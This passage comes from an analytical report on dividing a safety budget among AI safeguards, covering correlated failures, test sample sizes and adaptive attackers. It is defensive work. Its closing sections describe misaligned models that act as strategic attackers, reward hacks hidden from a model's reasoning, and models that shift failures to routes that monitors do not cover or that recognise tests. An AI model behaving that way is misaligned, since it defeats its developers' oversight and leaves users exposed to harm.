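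Itkin also considers whether to buy a few strong checkers or many medium ones for a large group of cheap AI agents that influence one another's answers. In the simplest version, where every agent is connected to every other, many medium checkers are the better purchase if each extra dollar spent on a checker improves it less than the last. Returns diminished in this way when Qwen3 models of different sizes checked facts and mathematics, but not when they traced what a piece of code does. However, the main result assumes that checkers always pull the group towards the truth, and an extension to imperfect checkers assumes that their errors are independent. Many medium checkers from one model family would presumably share some mistakes, which weakens the case for spreading the money among them.

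### Paying for independence

So far the developer has chosen safeguards as if the overlap between them were fixed. The developer can sometimes spend part of the budget on reducing that overlap, for example by rewriting an ambiguous policy that two classifiers learned from, or by moving a monitor to a different model.

The two layers from the power-law example show when this pays. With 4 units to spend on the layers, the best split left a joint miss probability of 3.1% if they failed independently. Add a shared cause with probability γ, and suppose that 1 unit would halve it. The other 3 units, divided as well as possible, leave 5.4% from independent failures. The developer is comparing

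γ + (1 − γ) × 3.1% with γ/2 + (1 − γ/2) × 5.4%

Paying to halve the shared cause gives a smaller total than improving the layers only if γ exceeds about 4.6%. At γ = 10%, it lowers the total from 12.8% to 10.1%. At γ = 2%, it raises the total from 5.1% to 6.3%, so the developer should keep improving the layers.

The threshold depends heavily on the budget. With 10 units instead of 4, independent failures of the layers leave only a 0.4% chance of failure, and giving up 1 unit raises this to 0.5%. Halving the shared cause is then worthwhile if γ exceeds about 0.23%. A small developer may therefore be right to ignore a shared cause that a well-funded one should spend money to reduce.

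When layers fail independently, their miss probabilities multiply, so the developer can compare purchases by their proportional cuts to those probabilities. A shared cause instead adds to the total miss probability. As long as γ and the layers' independent joint miss probability are both small, a percentage point off either is worth about the same, so the developer can compare purchases by how many percentage points they take off one or the other.

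The 4.6% threshold assumes that the developer removes half of the shared failures altogether, as a clearer policy might. Moving a monitor to another model may only separate the failures. Because the new model has flaws of its own, each layer still fails about as often as before, but the layers fail together less often. If 1 unit separates half of the shared failures, the threshold rises to roughly 10%. Fixing a shared cause is therefore worth considerably more than separating the layers it affects, if the developer can find a fix.

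Separating two safeguards can still be worthwhile even if it makes one of them much less accurate. In the example at the start of this section, the classifier misses 20% of cases, and a cause it shares with the safety training makes both fail in 5% of cases (γ). Together, they miss 5.8%. Rebuilding the classifier on an unrelated model might reduce γ to 2.5% but raise the classifier's own miss rate to 25%. The pair would then miss 4.2%. With γ at 2.5%, the rebuilt classifier could miss up to 45% of cases before the pair became worse than the original one.

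It is hard to know whether a change will reduce the overlap, since even judges from different companies made many of the same mistakes. A developer should run a cheap trial of the replacement on the cases that the existing safeguards miss before paying for a full rebuild. A change is also unlikely to reduce γ to zero. Jones (2025) warns that external events and shared vulnerabilities may still cause common failures, so after the first large reduction the next one will probably cost more.

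## Choosing safeguards when their effectiveness is uncertain

The calculations so far treat miss probabilities and γ as known numbers, but a developer has only estimates of them. The developer may have run too few tests, or the tests may differ from real use. The model that turns test results into a joint miss probability may also be wrong, for example because it assumes independence. More tests of the same kind fix only the first problem. Coit and Zio similarly distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about the model itself in engineering systems.

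### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a developer tests a stack of safeguards on 20 harmful cases and none gets through. If the true joint miss probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 13.9%, so at 95% confidence p could be as high as 13.9%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) reports that a fault-finding method, tested on a simulated system, raised no false alarms on 20 healthy components. The paper claims only that the true false-alarm rate was below 13.9%.

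To show that the rate is below p₀, a developer who sees no misses needs n cases, where

(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀) ≈ 3 / p₀

Showing that a safeguard misses no more than one case in a thousand takes 2,995 cases without a miss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed eight public test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would get a perfect score on AdvBench, a popular suite of 520 prompts, about 59% of the time.

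A stack also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is one in 2,000, half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that a test in this situation can reject a good system or accept a bad one. To give the same stack roughly an 80% chance of passing, a developer would need about 19,400 cases and could allow up to 12 misses.

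These numbers are based on independent cases, but people often write test prompts by varying a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in families of m, and results within a family have correlation ρ, the number of cases needed grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 2,995 cases become about 10,200. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) takes a conservative Bayesian approach to the same problem.

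One way to reduce testing is to run a slow safeguard only on the harmful cases that a fast classifier misses. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful cases, the slow safeguard has to miss fewer than 1% of those to bring the joint miss rate below one in a thousand. Showing this requires the slow safeguard to catch 299 of these cases without a miss. The developer still needs about 3,000 harmful cases to find 299 that the classifier misses.

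A test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones can also replace many prompts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to reduce the odds of a harm rate of one in 1,000, rather than one in 2,000, by the same factor. The percentages are illustrative, and a whole campaign counts as one trial however many prompts the team tries. A failed campaign is no evidence of safety if it was equally likely to fail against a safe system and an unsafe one.

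Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces a given harmful behaviour, instead of just counting failures. The largest of these probabilities rise predictably with the number of queries, which let the researchers forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

The amount of evidence needed before release depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Kaur's rule is to release a system once the odds that it is unsafe fall below the harm of a needless delay divided by the harm of an unsafe release. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds start even, testing has to reduce the odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe system gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts and a safe system to one in 2,000, that takes 9,204 prompts without a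 harmful answer.

### When the tests differ from real use

A large test provides little evidence about kinds of attack it leaves out. Suppose a developer has shown that the stack misses at most 0.1% of cases like those in the test, but 2% of real harmful cases are of some other kind. The stack might miss all of those, so the true joint miss probability could be as high as 2.1%. Testing ten times as many cases of the original kinds would lower this bound only to about 2.0%, so the developer should spend the money on finding new kinds of case instead.

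The gap can be large. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, for example, every layer missed most of the cases in a third-party set. Kaur compared two public suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a suite resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But those queries were ordinary traffic, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the suites resemble real attacks.

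Zhu and Chang recommend leaving a case out of the score if it didn't really test the system. They excluded 17 of their 72 units for lack of evidence before scoring. This recommendation carries over to safeguards. If an agent never tries to leave its sandbox, the developer shouldn't count that run as a success for the sandbox.

The other is to watch for changes in use and measure again when they happen. Zhu and Chang's change detector raised 29 alarms on 45 fault-free samples. All 29 came from samples where demand had changed, and the detector raised none on the 15 samples that matched its reference conditions. An alarm like this means that a safeguard's measured miss probability may be out of date, not that the safeguard has failed.

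### Shared ignorance acts like correlation

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that attackers will use familiar methods and a 10% chance that they will use new ones. Each of two layers misses 5% of harmful cases if the methods are familiar and 80% if they are new. Within each scenario, the two layers miss cases independently of each other.

Each layer's average miss probability is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%, or 12.5%. Squaring this gives 1.6%, but the true average for the pair is

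0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.80² = 6.6%

Because both layers are bad in the same world, the developer has to multiply their miss probabilities within each world and then average the products across worlds. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the same answer, with possible worlds in place of cases. The variance of the miss probability across worlds is 5.1%, which has the same effect as a miss correlation (φ) of 0.46.

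But the developer could not find that correlation by testing. In the familiar world, it would measure a 5% miss rate for each layer and a φ of zero. The correlation comes from the developer's uncertainty about which world it is in, and would disappear if the developer found out. The developer can't learn this from old test cases, which the layers handle equally well in both worlds, but a handful of real attacks would be enough, since layers that miss 80% of cases fail almost at once.

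The unfamiliar world accounts for about 97% of the pair's joint misses, so that is where money does the most good:

| Change to the two layers | Joint miss probability |
|---|---|
| None | 6.6% |
| Cut each layer's misses in the familiar world from 5% to 1% | 6.4% |
| Add a third layer like the other two | 5.1% |
| Add a layer that misses 40% in both worlds | 2.7% |

The layer in the last row is a much better purchase than the one above it, even though it is more than three times as bad on average and looks eight times as bad in tests on familiar attacks. This further supports containment measures, whose effectiveness may depend less on how an attack is worded, although a new attack could target the sandbox itself.

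A developer can treat doubt about the failure model the same way. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's comparison, nine reviewers all miss 4.64% of faults if a shared cause explains why their misses overlap, and 0.94% if varying difficulty does. A developer who finds the two models equally likely should expect 2.8%. Going from three reviewers to nine would then lower the expected miss rate by about 1.1 percentage points, but nearly all of that gain comes from the varying-difficulty model. It therefore makes sense to test three or four reviewers together before paying for nine.

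### Three ways to choose without knowing γ

In the earlier partner-choice example, a developer had to add either a classifier or a permission rule to safety training that misses 10% of cases. Now suppose the classifier's γ is equally likely to be 0 or 5%, while the permission rule still shares no cause of failure with the training.

| Added safeguard | Both miss, if γ = 0 | Both miss, if γ = 5% | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
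|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 2.0% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 1.8 points |
| Permission rule | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points |

The classifier has a very slightly lower expected risk. This holds as long as the probability that γ is 5% is below about 53%, so a small increase in that probability would reverse the choice.

A developer who cares only about the worst case would buy the permission rule. This approach needs no probabilities, but it gives the same answer whether the bad case has a 1% or a 50% chance. It also favours safeguards whose uncertainty the analyst has overlooked. The permission rule's 4.0% miss rate assumes that its γ is exactly zero. If its γ could also be 5%, the permission rule and the training would both miss 6.8% in the worst case, and the developer would choose the classifier instead.

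Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. In the notation of *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014), a plan T with loss F(T, c) in circumstances c has regret F(T, c) − F*(c), where F*(c) is the lowest loss any plan could have had. Buying the classifier gives a result 1.8 points worse than buying the permission rule if γ is 5%, while buying the rule gives a result 2.0 points worse than buying the classifier if γ is 0. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours the classifier.

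This method has an odd weakness: an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the developer could also buy a monitor for the failures that the classifier and the training may share. The training and this monitor together miss 3.5% of cases if γ is 5% and 7% if it is 0. The monitor's largest regret is 5 points, so the method would not choose it. But adding the monitor as an option raises the classifier's largest regret to 2.3 points, because the monitor would be the best choice if γ were 5%. The method now chooses the permission rule, whose largest regret is still 2.0 points.

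Choosing at random can lower the largest expected regret, and a company with several products can get a similar effect by splitting its traffic between safeguards. If it puts the classifier on half its traffic and the permission rule on the other half, its average regret is at most 1.0 point, about half the maximum for either safeguard alone. It would also learn something about γ from the traffic with the classifier.

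Expected risk is probably the best default for these decisions, so long as the developer gives enough weight to the most damaging cases and calculates the risk in each possible world before averaging, rather than averaging the miss probabilities first. Looking at the worst case is a useful way to check whether someone has left out a serious possibility.

### What a test is worth

The developer could also find out γ before buying. If γ is 0, the developer would buy the classifier, and 2.0% of harmful attempts would get past both safeguards. If γ is 5%, they would buy the permission rule, and 4.0% would get past both. The average is 3.0%, compared with 3.9% for buying the classifier without knowing γ. A perfect test of γ is therefore worth as much as any other measure that cuts the joint miss probability by 0.9 percentage points. For a system that faces 10,000 harmful attempts a year, about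 90 fewer would get through.

Real tests aren't perfect, but this one needn't be large. Among the cases the training misses, the classifier also misses 20% if γ is 0 and 58% if γ is 5%. The developer can collect some of those cases, run the classifier on them, and buy it only if it misses few enough:

| Cases tested, all missed by the training | Buy the classifier if it misses at most | Expected joint miss probability |
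|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 7 | 3.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 3.0% |

Five cases that the training misses are enough to capture about 60% of the possible benefit, and 20 are enough to capture more than 90%. Finding 20 means running about 200 harmful cases through the model. Choosing the better of two safeguards therefore takes far fewer cases than proving that a stack is safe, which takes thousands.

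The test is most useful when the choice is close. If the developer thought γ had only a 10% chance of being 5%, the classifier would already be clearly the better choice, and even a perfect test would cut the expected joint miss probability by only about 0.2 percentage points. Also, a test on old attacks does not measure γ for new ones.

### How reliability engineers handle uncertain estimates

According to Coit and Zio, early research on optimising reliability ignored uncertainty in the estimates. Later methods differ mainly in how much the designer has to know.

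*The Robust Deviation Redundancy Allocation Problem With Interval Component Reliabilities* (Feizollahi and Modarres, 2012) chooses the design with the smallest maximum regret, using only a lower and an upper bound on each component's reliability. *System redundancy optimization with uncertain stress-based component reliability* (Chatwattanasiri, Coit and Wattanapongsakorn, 2016) minimises the maximum regret over future operating conditions. Uncertainty about those conditions is similar to the problem of safeguard tests that differ from real use.

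*The robust redundancy allocation problem in series-parallel systems with budgeted uncertainty* (Feizollahi, 2014) uses a less pessimistic method. Budgeted uncertainty generally means assuming a limit on the total error in the estimates, so a design needn't survive every component being at its worst. This assumption is reasonable for pumps and valves whose estimates have unrelated errors, but it is risky for AI safeguards because one new attack method could make several estimates wrong at once.

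*Distributionally Robust Design for Redundancy Allocation* assumes slightly more knowledge, such as the average and spread of each component's lifetime. It looks for the cheapest design that stays reliable enough under every distribution consistent with those facts. Too much caution can leave a developer with no basis for choosing. If the training misses 10% of cases and nothing is known about overlap, the joint miss probability could be as high as 10% whether the developer adds the classifier or the permission rule. Even a rough upper limit on γ would help the developer choose between them.

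Designers who can put probabilities on their estimates have more options. They can maximise a low percentile of the system's estimated reliability, trade the estimate off against its variance, or minimise its relative spread while meeting a reliability target (Coit, Jin and Tekiner, 2009, *Review and comparison of system reliability optimization algorithms considering reliability estimation uncertainty*). Coit and Zio think many designers would accept slightly lower expected reliability for a more certain estimate.

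The choice of percentile matters when the danger is rare but severe. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar attacks, the developer can be 90% confident that the joint miss probability is at most 0.25%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 64%.

*A confidence-based approach to reliability design considering correlated failures* (Fiondella, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes how to design a product to maximise the manufacturer's confidence that it will make a profit. In its examples, designs chosen by accounting for correlated failures consistently protected profits better than designs chosen by assuming that failures were independent.

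In *Reliability Optimization for Series Systems under Uncertain Component Reliability*, Ge, Peng and colleagues (2015) measured what it costs to ignore uncertainty by comparing three methods in 243 versions of a problem. In each version, a manufacturer chooses a cheap or an expensive design for each of ten components, and pays a penalty if the system's total downtime exceeds a limit.

| What the method ignores | Average lifetime cost above the best plan |
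|---|---|
| Chance variation in failures, and uncertainty about failure rates | 83.2% |
| Only uncertainty about failure rates | 1.61% |
| Neither | 0.02% |

The first method uses only average downtime. Because the average never exceeded the limit, the method predicted no penalties and always picked the cheap designs, while the best plans used expensive designs for about 60% of components. Ignoring only the uncertainty about failure rates gave a plan that differed from the best one about half the time but usually cost nearly the same.

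The 1.61% figure may be a poor guide to AI safeguards. Ge and colleagues studied components in series whose estimates had independent errors, which partly cancel when the designer adds up downtime. When safeguards work in parallel, their miss probabilities multiply, and shared ignorance makes the errors in those estimates correlated. In the two-world example, ignoring this correlation made the pair look four times as safe as it was.

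### Acting on rough estimates

Experts will have to estimate many of these numbers, since nobody has measured γ for most pairs of safeguards. The main argument for using their estimates is that a developer has to assume some value for γ. Leaving it out of the calculation amounts to setting it at zero, which is probably the least believable value for two safeguards built on the same model. A rough estimate is also often enough. In the partner-choice example, the developer only has to judge whether γ is above or below about 2.7%, so an expert who is confident that it lies between 4% and 10% doesn't need to be more precise.

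Expert estimates can be biased as well as imprecise. Coit and Zio point out that analysts focus on the information they consider important and neglect the rest, and that people with different backgrounds read the same data differently. When the data conflict, collecting more may only add to the conflict. Kundu (2020), in *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy*, uses ranges whose end points are themselves uncertain, partly because several experts may evaluate the same component. Experts on AI safeguards also read the same papers and run the same benchmarks, so agreement among five of them may provide little more evidence than one expert's estimate.

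Putting an estimate in a spreadsheet can also make it look more reliable than it is. The classifier's 0.1-point advantage in expected risk comes entirely from a guess that two values of γ are equally likely, which is too weak a basis for a purchase.

When two safeguards have similar expected results, choosing the wrong one does little harm. Suppose three experts estimate the probability that γ is 5% as 20%, 40% and 60%. The first two would buy the classifier, and the third would buy the permission rule. If the third expert is right and the developer buys the classifier, the expected joint miss probability is 4.3% instead of 4.0%. Knowing γ before choosing would lower it to 3.2%. The developer would therefore do better to test the classifier on 20 cases that the training missed than to keep debating whose estimate to use.

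## Spending against an attacker who adapts

The unknown quantities so far, such as γ, have true values that don't depend on what the developer buys. But when an attacker can observe the safeguards and choose where to attack, the chance of an attack on a weak point depends partly on how weak the developer has left it.

Suppose attackers can reach a system by two routes, and have so far used the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. If the developer spends x units on a route, an attack on it succeeds with probability 1/(1 + x). A developer with 4 units who treats the 90% and 10% as fixed will minimise

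0.9/(1 + x₁) + 0.1/(1 + x₂)

The best plan by this measure spends 3.5 units on the first route and 0.5 on the second.

| Spending on each route | Success on the first route | Success on the second route | Average, if attackers keep their habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 and 0.5 | 22.2% | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| 2 and 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

An attacker who notices the first plan will switch to the second route and succeed 66.7% of the time. Under the equal split, switching gains the attacker nothing. Compared with the first plan, the equal split raises the attack success rate by 6.7 percentage points if attackers keep their habits and lowers it by 33.3 points if they switch. Planning for the worst case makes sense here because the attacker can choose it, though it can be too cautious when nobody is choosing.

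The developer should equalise the attacker's expected gain on each route, and equal spending does this only because the two routes are alike. If money were half as effective on the second route, so that attacks there succeeded with probability 1/(1 + x/2), the best split would be 1.33 units on the first route and 2.67 on the second, and attacks on either would succeed 42.9% of the time.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found the same contrast in how best to defend many sites. The best policy against chance concentrates money where it has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy divides money proportionally, which is the common practice.

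Shared causes of failure also become more dangerous when an attacker adapts. If 4% of harmful cases get past every layer and cases arrive at random, 4% of the possible harm occurs. An attacker who learns which cases get through can send only those. The procedure for buying added coverage has a similar weakness, because it weights each case by how common it is. The developer should therefore also identify which kind of attack would do the most harm under each affordable set of safeguards, and prefer the set where that harm is smallest.

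### What records of past attacks leave out

A developer might hope to learn the attackers' preferences from incident records. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show with invented data how this can go wrong:

| Attackers | Success with method A | Success with method B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 46% (505 of 1,100) | 11% (110 of 1,011) |
| Skilled | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
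| Unskilled | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |

A defender who has only the first row would strengthen the defences against A. But B works about twice as well for both groups, and it looks less dangerous only because unskilled attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. If better defences against A pushed everyone to B, the success rate within each group would roughly double. Similarly, an AI product will look safer than it is if most of its attackers so far have been amateurs.

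Attackers may also learn something before they strike. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Without a defence, either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from both to 200,000.

If the attacker can't learn more, B is the attacker's obvious choice, and defending only against B leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 for splitting the defence. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and turns to A if it wouldn't, defending only against B leaves 180,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 for splitting. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, even when the defender's information is the same. Brown and Cox recommend choosing a defence that does reasonably well across the whole range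 of things the attacker might know. This advice seems especially relevant to AI products, because anyone with an account can easily try things out.

### Making attacks expensive

The developer can also try to make attacks too costly to attempt. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) models an attacker who sees all the defences and plans the cheapest attack. The attacker targets components one at a time, each at most once, until the system fails or the remaining attacks can't bring it down. An attack on component i costs cᵢ and succeeds with a fixed probability sᵢ, independently of the others. Spending xᵢ on defence raises the attacker's cost to cᵢ + axᵢ but doesn't change sᵢ. The defender tries to make the cheapest plan as expensive as possible.

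If the components are in series, the attacker needs to break only one, and starts with the lowest ratio of cost to chance of success, cᵢ/sᵢ. If they are in parallel, the attacker has to break them all, and starts with the lowest ratio of cost to chance of failure, cᵢ/(1 − sᵢ). Azaiez and Bier call the component that the attacker would try first the most attractive. Their main theorem gives the same spending rule for both arrangements, and for systems that combine them:

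1. Spend on the most attractive component until it is only as attractive as the next one.
2. Then spend on both, keeping them equally attractive, until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out.

Suppose an attacker tries two routes in series, stopping at the first success, and the defender has 18 units to spend. Each unit spent on a route raises the cost of attacking it by one unit (a = 1). Attacking the first route initially costs 10 and succeeds half the time, so the ratio of cost to success probability is 20. Attacking the second costs 12 and succeeds 30% of the time, for a ratio of 40. The defender spends 10 units on the first route to raise its ratio to 40, then 5 more on the first and 3 on the second to raise both ratios to 50. The attacker's cheapest plan then costs 32.5 on average, compared with 29.5 if the defender splits the 18 units equally and 31.6 if the defender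 spends them all on the first route.

Under this rule, money spent on parallel layers can, surprisingly, do more at the strong layer than at the weak one. Suppose an attack on either of two layers costs 10, and succeeds 20% of the time against the strong layer and 80% against the weak one. The attacker tries the strong layer first, because if that fails there is no point in attacking the weak one. Spending ten units on the strong layer raises the expected cost of an attack from 12 to 22. Spending them on the weak layer raises it only to 14, because the attacker reaches that layer only one time in five.

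This result concerns deterrence. An attacker who can afford the higher cost succeeds as often as before, so the result doesn't justify neglecting a weak layer when the aim is to stop attacks. The rule also assumes that a given sum raises the attacker's cost by the same amount wherever the defender spends it. If a moderately attractive component is much cheaper to strengthen, it may deserve money first. Azaiez and Bier doubt that the model suits computer attacks that cost almost nothing. Sending another prompt to an AI system is nearly free, but participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent thousands of hours on a well-defended system.

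The defender also has to judge how attractive each target is to the attacker. Hausken (2007), in *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers*, warns that a defender who equalises losses across targets using its own valuations may waste money on targets that no attacker wants. If there are several attackers, the relevant value for each target is the one placed on it by the attacker who wants it most.

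When a safeguard can't cover everything at once, unpredictability helps. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) applies security games to AI oversight. In these games, a defender commits to a strategy for protecting several targets, which may involve choosing at random, and an attacker observes the strategy and picks one target. Suppose a team can inspect one of two AI workloads each day and will stop any attack on the one it inspects. An attack does 3 units of harm on the first workload and 1 on the second. If the team always inspects the first, the attacker picks the second and does 1 unit of harm. If the team inspects the first on a random 75% of days and the second on the rest, the expected harm is 0.75 units whichever workload the attacker picks. This works even if the attacker knows the 75% figure, as long as they can't predict which workload the team will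 inspect on a given day.

Finding and repairing flaws quickly can deter attackers too. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe a race in which a developer tries to find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it. If the attacker wins, the exploit is useful only until the developer repairs it. Searching stops being worthwhile for the attacker when

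discovery rate × repair rate ≥ θ

Here θ is the attacker's benefit per day of access, times the search rate per unit of effort, divided by the cost of that unit. If θ is 4 and both rates are 1, the attacker wins half the time. Doubling either rate lowers this to 29%, and doubling both makes the attack pointless. But if effort costs the attacker almost nothing, θ becomes very large and the defender cannot deter the attack.

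Full deterrence may not be worth buying even when it is achievable. Majumdar and Chavan show that, for a fixed repair rate, it is worth buying only if raising the discovery rate by one unit costs no more than L/(2θ), where L is the developer's loss per day of compromise. If it costs more, the developer should accept some attacks.

### Detection or prevention

Detection can also redirect an attacker towards harm that detection can't stop. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study this for AI agents that take financial actions. They use "detection" to mean monitoring and response, which can limit reversible harm. They use "prevention" to mean removing a dangerous ability in advance, for example by withdrawing an agent's permission to make large payments.

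In one model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel that detection covers and one that it doesn't. In a numerical example, the share going to the uncovered channel rises from 14% with no detection to 99.8% with heavy detection, and the harm done through it rises from 0.15 to 0.40. Total harm still falls, from about 1.08 to 0.40. So detection makes things worse in this example only if harm through the uncovered channel is much more serious than harm through the covered one, as irreversible harm would be.

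Nagaraj and Lee build this effect into a theorem about how to divide a budget B. If the developer spends D on detection and B − D on prevention, total risk is

b e^(−D) + λ(1 + δD) e^(−2(B − D))

The first term is reversible harm, which starts at b and falls with detection. The second is irreversible harm, which grows with the attacker's capability λ. Prevention lowers it at double strength because it removes both the opportunity and part of the attacker's reason to try. The factor 1 + δD represents the effort that detection redirects.

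Moving the first small amount of money from prevention to detection saves b per unit and costs λ(2 + δ)e^(−2B). The risk curve is convex, so if that first move doesn't help, no larger one will. The whole budget should therefore go to prevention once the attacker's capability reaches

λ* = b e^(2B) / (2 + δ)

With B, b and δ all equal to 1, the capability threshold is 2.46. At a capability of 1, the best plan is to spend about a quarter of the budget on detection. At a capability of 3.69, 1.5 times the threshold, the risk is 1.50 with no spending on detection and 2.65 with half the budget spent on it.

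Nagaraj and Lee have not calibrated these illustrative numbers to any real system. Doubling the budget B raises the threshold from 2.46 to 18.2, so a better-funded developer should keep some detection against much more capable attackers.

The assumption that detection never stops an irreversible act affects the threshold more than the redirected effort does. With no redirection, the threshold rises only to 3.69. If detection also reduced irreversible harm at half the rate that prevention does, it would rise to 7.39. The theorem is therefore a fairly good argument against relying on alarms that people answer half an hour later, at least where an agent can do permanent damage in seconds. It is a much weaker argument against a classifier that checks each action before it runs, because such a classifier can block the irreversible act.

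### Many weak layers or one strong one

Defence in depth may also be less useful against an intelligent attacker. In the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argued that a capable enough attacker may get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort, in which case one highly secure layer would be better. For instance, consumer firewalls and antivirus software won't stop a state's hackers, however many of them a company installs. OscarD thinks this matters for AI because the adversary may be a superhuman AI or a powerful state.

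Enough weak layers can beat a strong one if they fail independently. Dung and Mai's comparison of ten mediocre techniques with one good one likewise depends on whether the techniques fail together. The tank analogy fits layers that all stop the same unskilled attackers and let every skilled one through.

OscarD gives several replies to the argument for a single layer. A layer that can't stop an attacker may still delay them, reveal the attack or use up their resources. Suppose each of ten weak layers delays a skilled attacker by five minutes and has an independent 20% chance of raising an alarm as the attacker gets past. The chance of at least one alarm is 89%. If staff need 30 minutes to respond, only alarms from the first four layers come in time, and the chance of at least one of those is 59%. Warning can therefore be very valuable, but the layers that provide it should come early, and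 staff have to be ready to respond.

The strong layer may also be weaker than the developer believes, because carefully checked software can contain an unknown flaw and an argument that a system is safe can contain a mistake. Suppose a developer believes that a layer misses 0.1% of attacks, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong and the layer misses half. Its expected miss rate is then 2.6%. Cutting the 0.1% figure to a tenth lowers the expected rate only to 2.5%, while adding an independent layer that misses half of all attacks lowers it to 1.3%.

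Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers don't choose between many weak barriers and one good one. They add a second barrier because even a great one can fail, but having two doesn't justify making either one weak. OscarD answered that limited resources force the choice anyway. Extra layers also make a system harder to analyse, and their interactions can create new weaknesses.

For a proof that a superintelligent AI is aligned, OscarD would much prefer one strong, easily checked argument to many vaguer ones, but admits that arguments of the first kind are hard to find. A sensible budget probably first funds at least one layer that the most capable expected attacker can't easily beat, then adds layers that make different demands on the attacker or give early warning. If no affordable layer is that strong, delay and warning matter more.

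### When a misaligned model counts as an attacker

A misaligned model may or may not behave like an adaptive attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misalignment as knowingly causing harm against the developers' intent, but it counts harm as "knowing" if the reason for it lies anywhere in the model or its training. If a model jokes about death to a user at a funeral because nobody told it about the funeral, that is a mistake rather than misalignment.

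By this definition, a model that learned to flatter people because raters rewarded flattery is misaligned, even if it has no plan and ignores the safeguards. The developer can treat its failures as ordinary faults, which occur at some rate and don't shift in response when a safeguard changes. A model should count as an adaptive attacker if it pursues an aim that the safeguards obstruct, can learn what they cover, and can choose another way to achieve that aim. Nagaraj and Lee similarly distinguish accidents, whose timing and target depend on chance, from attacks, where an opponent chooses them.

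A model can adapt to a safeguard during training without planning to. For example, the share of reward hacks that a model's written reasoning didn't mention rose in the run where Google mistakenly penalised that reasoning. A developer who trains a model against a safeguard should therefore expect the model's failures to shift to ones the safeguard doesn't cover.

One bad outcome won't show which kind of model the developer has. As *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. A better test is to strengthen the safeguard on one route in a random half of runs. If misbehaviour on the other route increases in those runs, the model is adapting. If it doesn't increase, that is weaker evidence that the model isn't adapting, because a capable model might recognise the test.

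The developer may have to spend the money before knowing whether the model is strategic. *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker* studies this problem for terrorism. In the two-route example, the developer would have to compromise between spending for a model that fails by the first route 90% of the time, whatever the developer does, and spending for one that always picks the weaker route.

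| Chance that the model adapts | Best spending on each route | Success on the weaker route | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 and 0.5 | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| 10% | 3.04 and 0.96 | 51.1% | 29.7% |
| 25% | 2.54 and 1.46 | 40.7% | 32.3% |
| 44% or more | 2 and 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Even a 10% chance of adaptation nearly doubles the best amount to spend on the second route. If the developer had to choose between the first and last plans, the equal split would be better once the chance of adaptation exceeded about 17%.

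## How large the safety budget should be and when to spend it

The methods so far divide a budget of fixed size. To judge whether that budget is large enough, a developer needs to know its marginal value, which is how much risk one more dollar would remove if spent on the best available safeguard.

### What one more unit is worth

Take the two power-law layers from earlier, which miss (1 + x)^(−2) and (1 + x)^(−1) of harmful cases after the developer spends x on them, and which fail independently. With a budget B of at least 1 unit, the best split leaves a joint miss probability of

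27 / (4(B + 2)³)

A fifth unit lowers the risk from 3.1% to 2.0%, and an eleventh lowers it from 0.39% to 0.31%. The fifth unit removes about 14 times as much risk as the eleventh.

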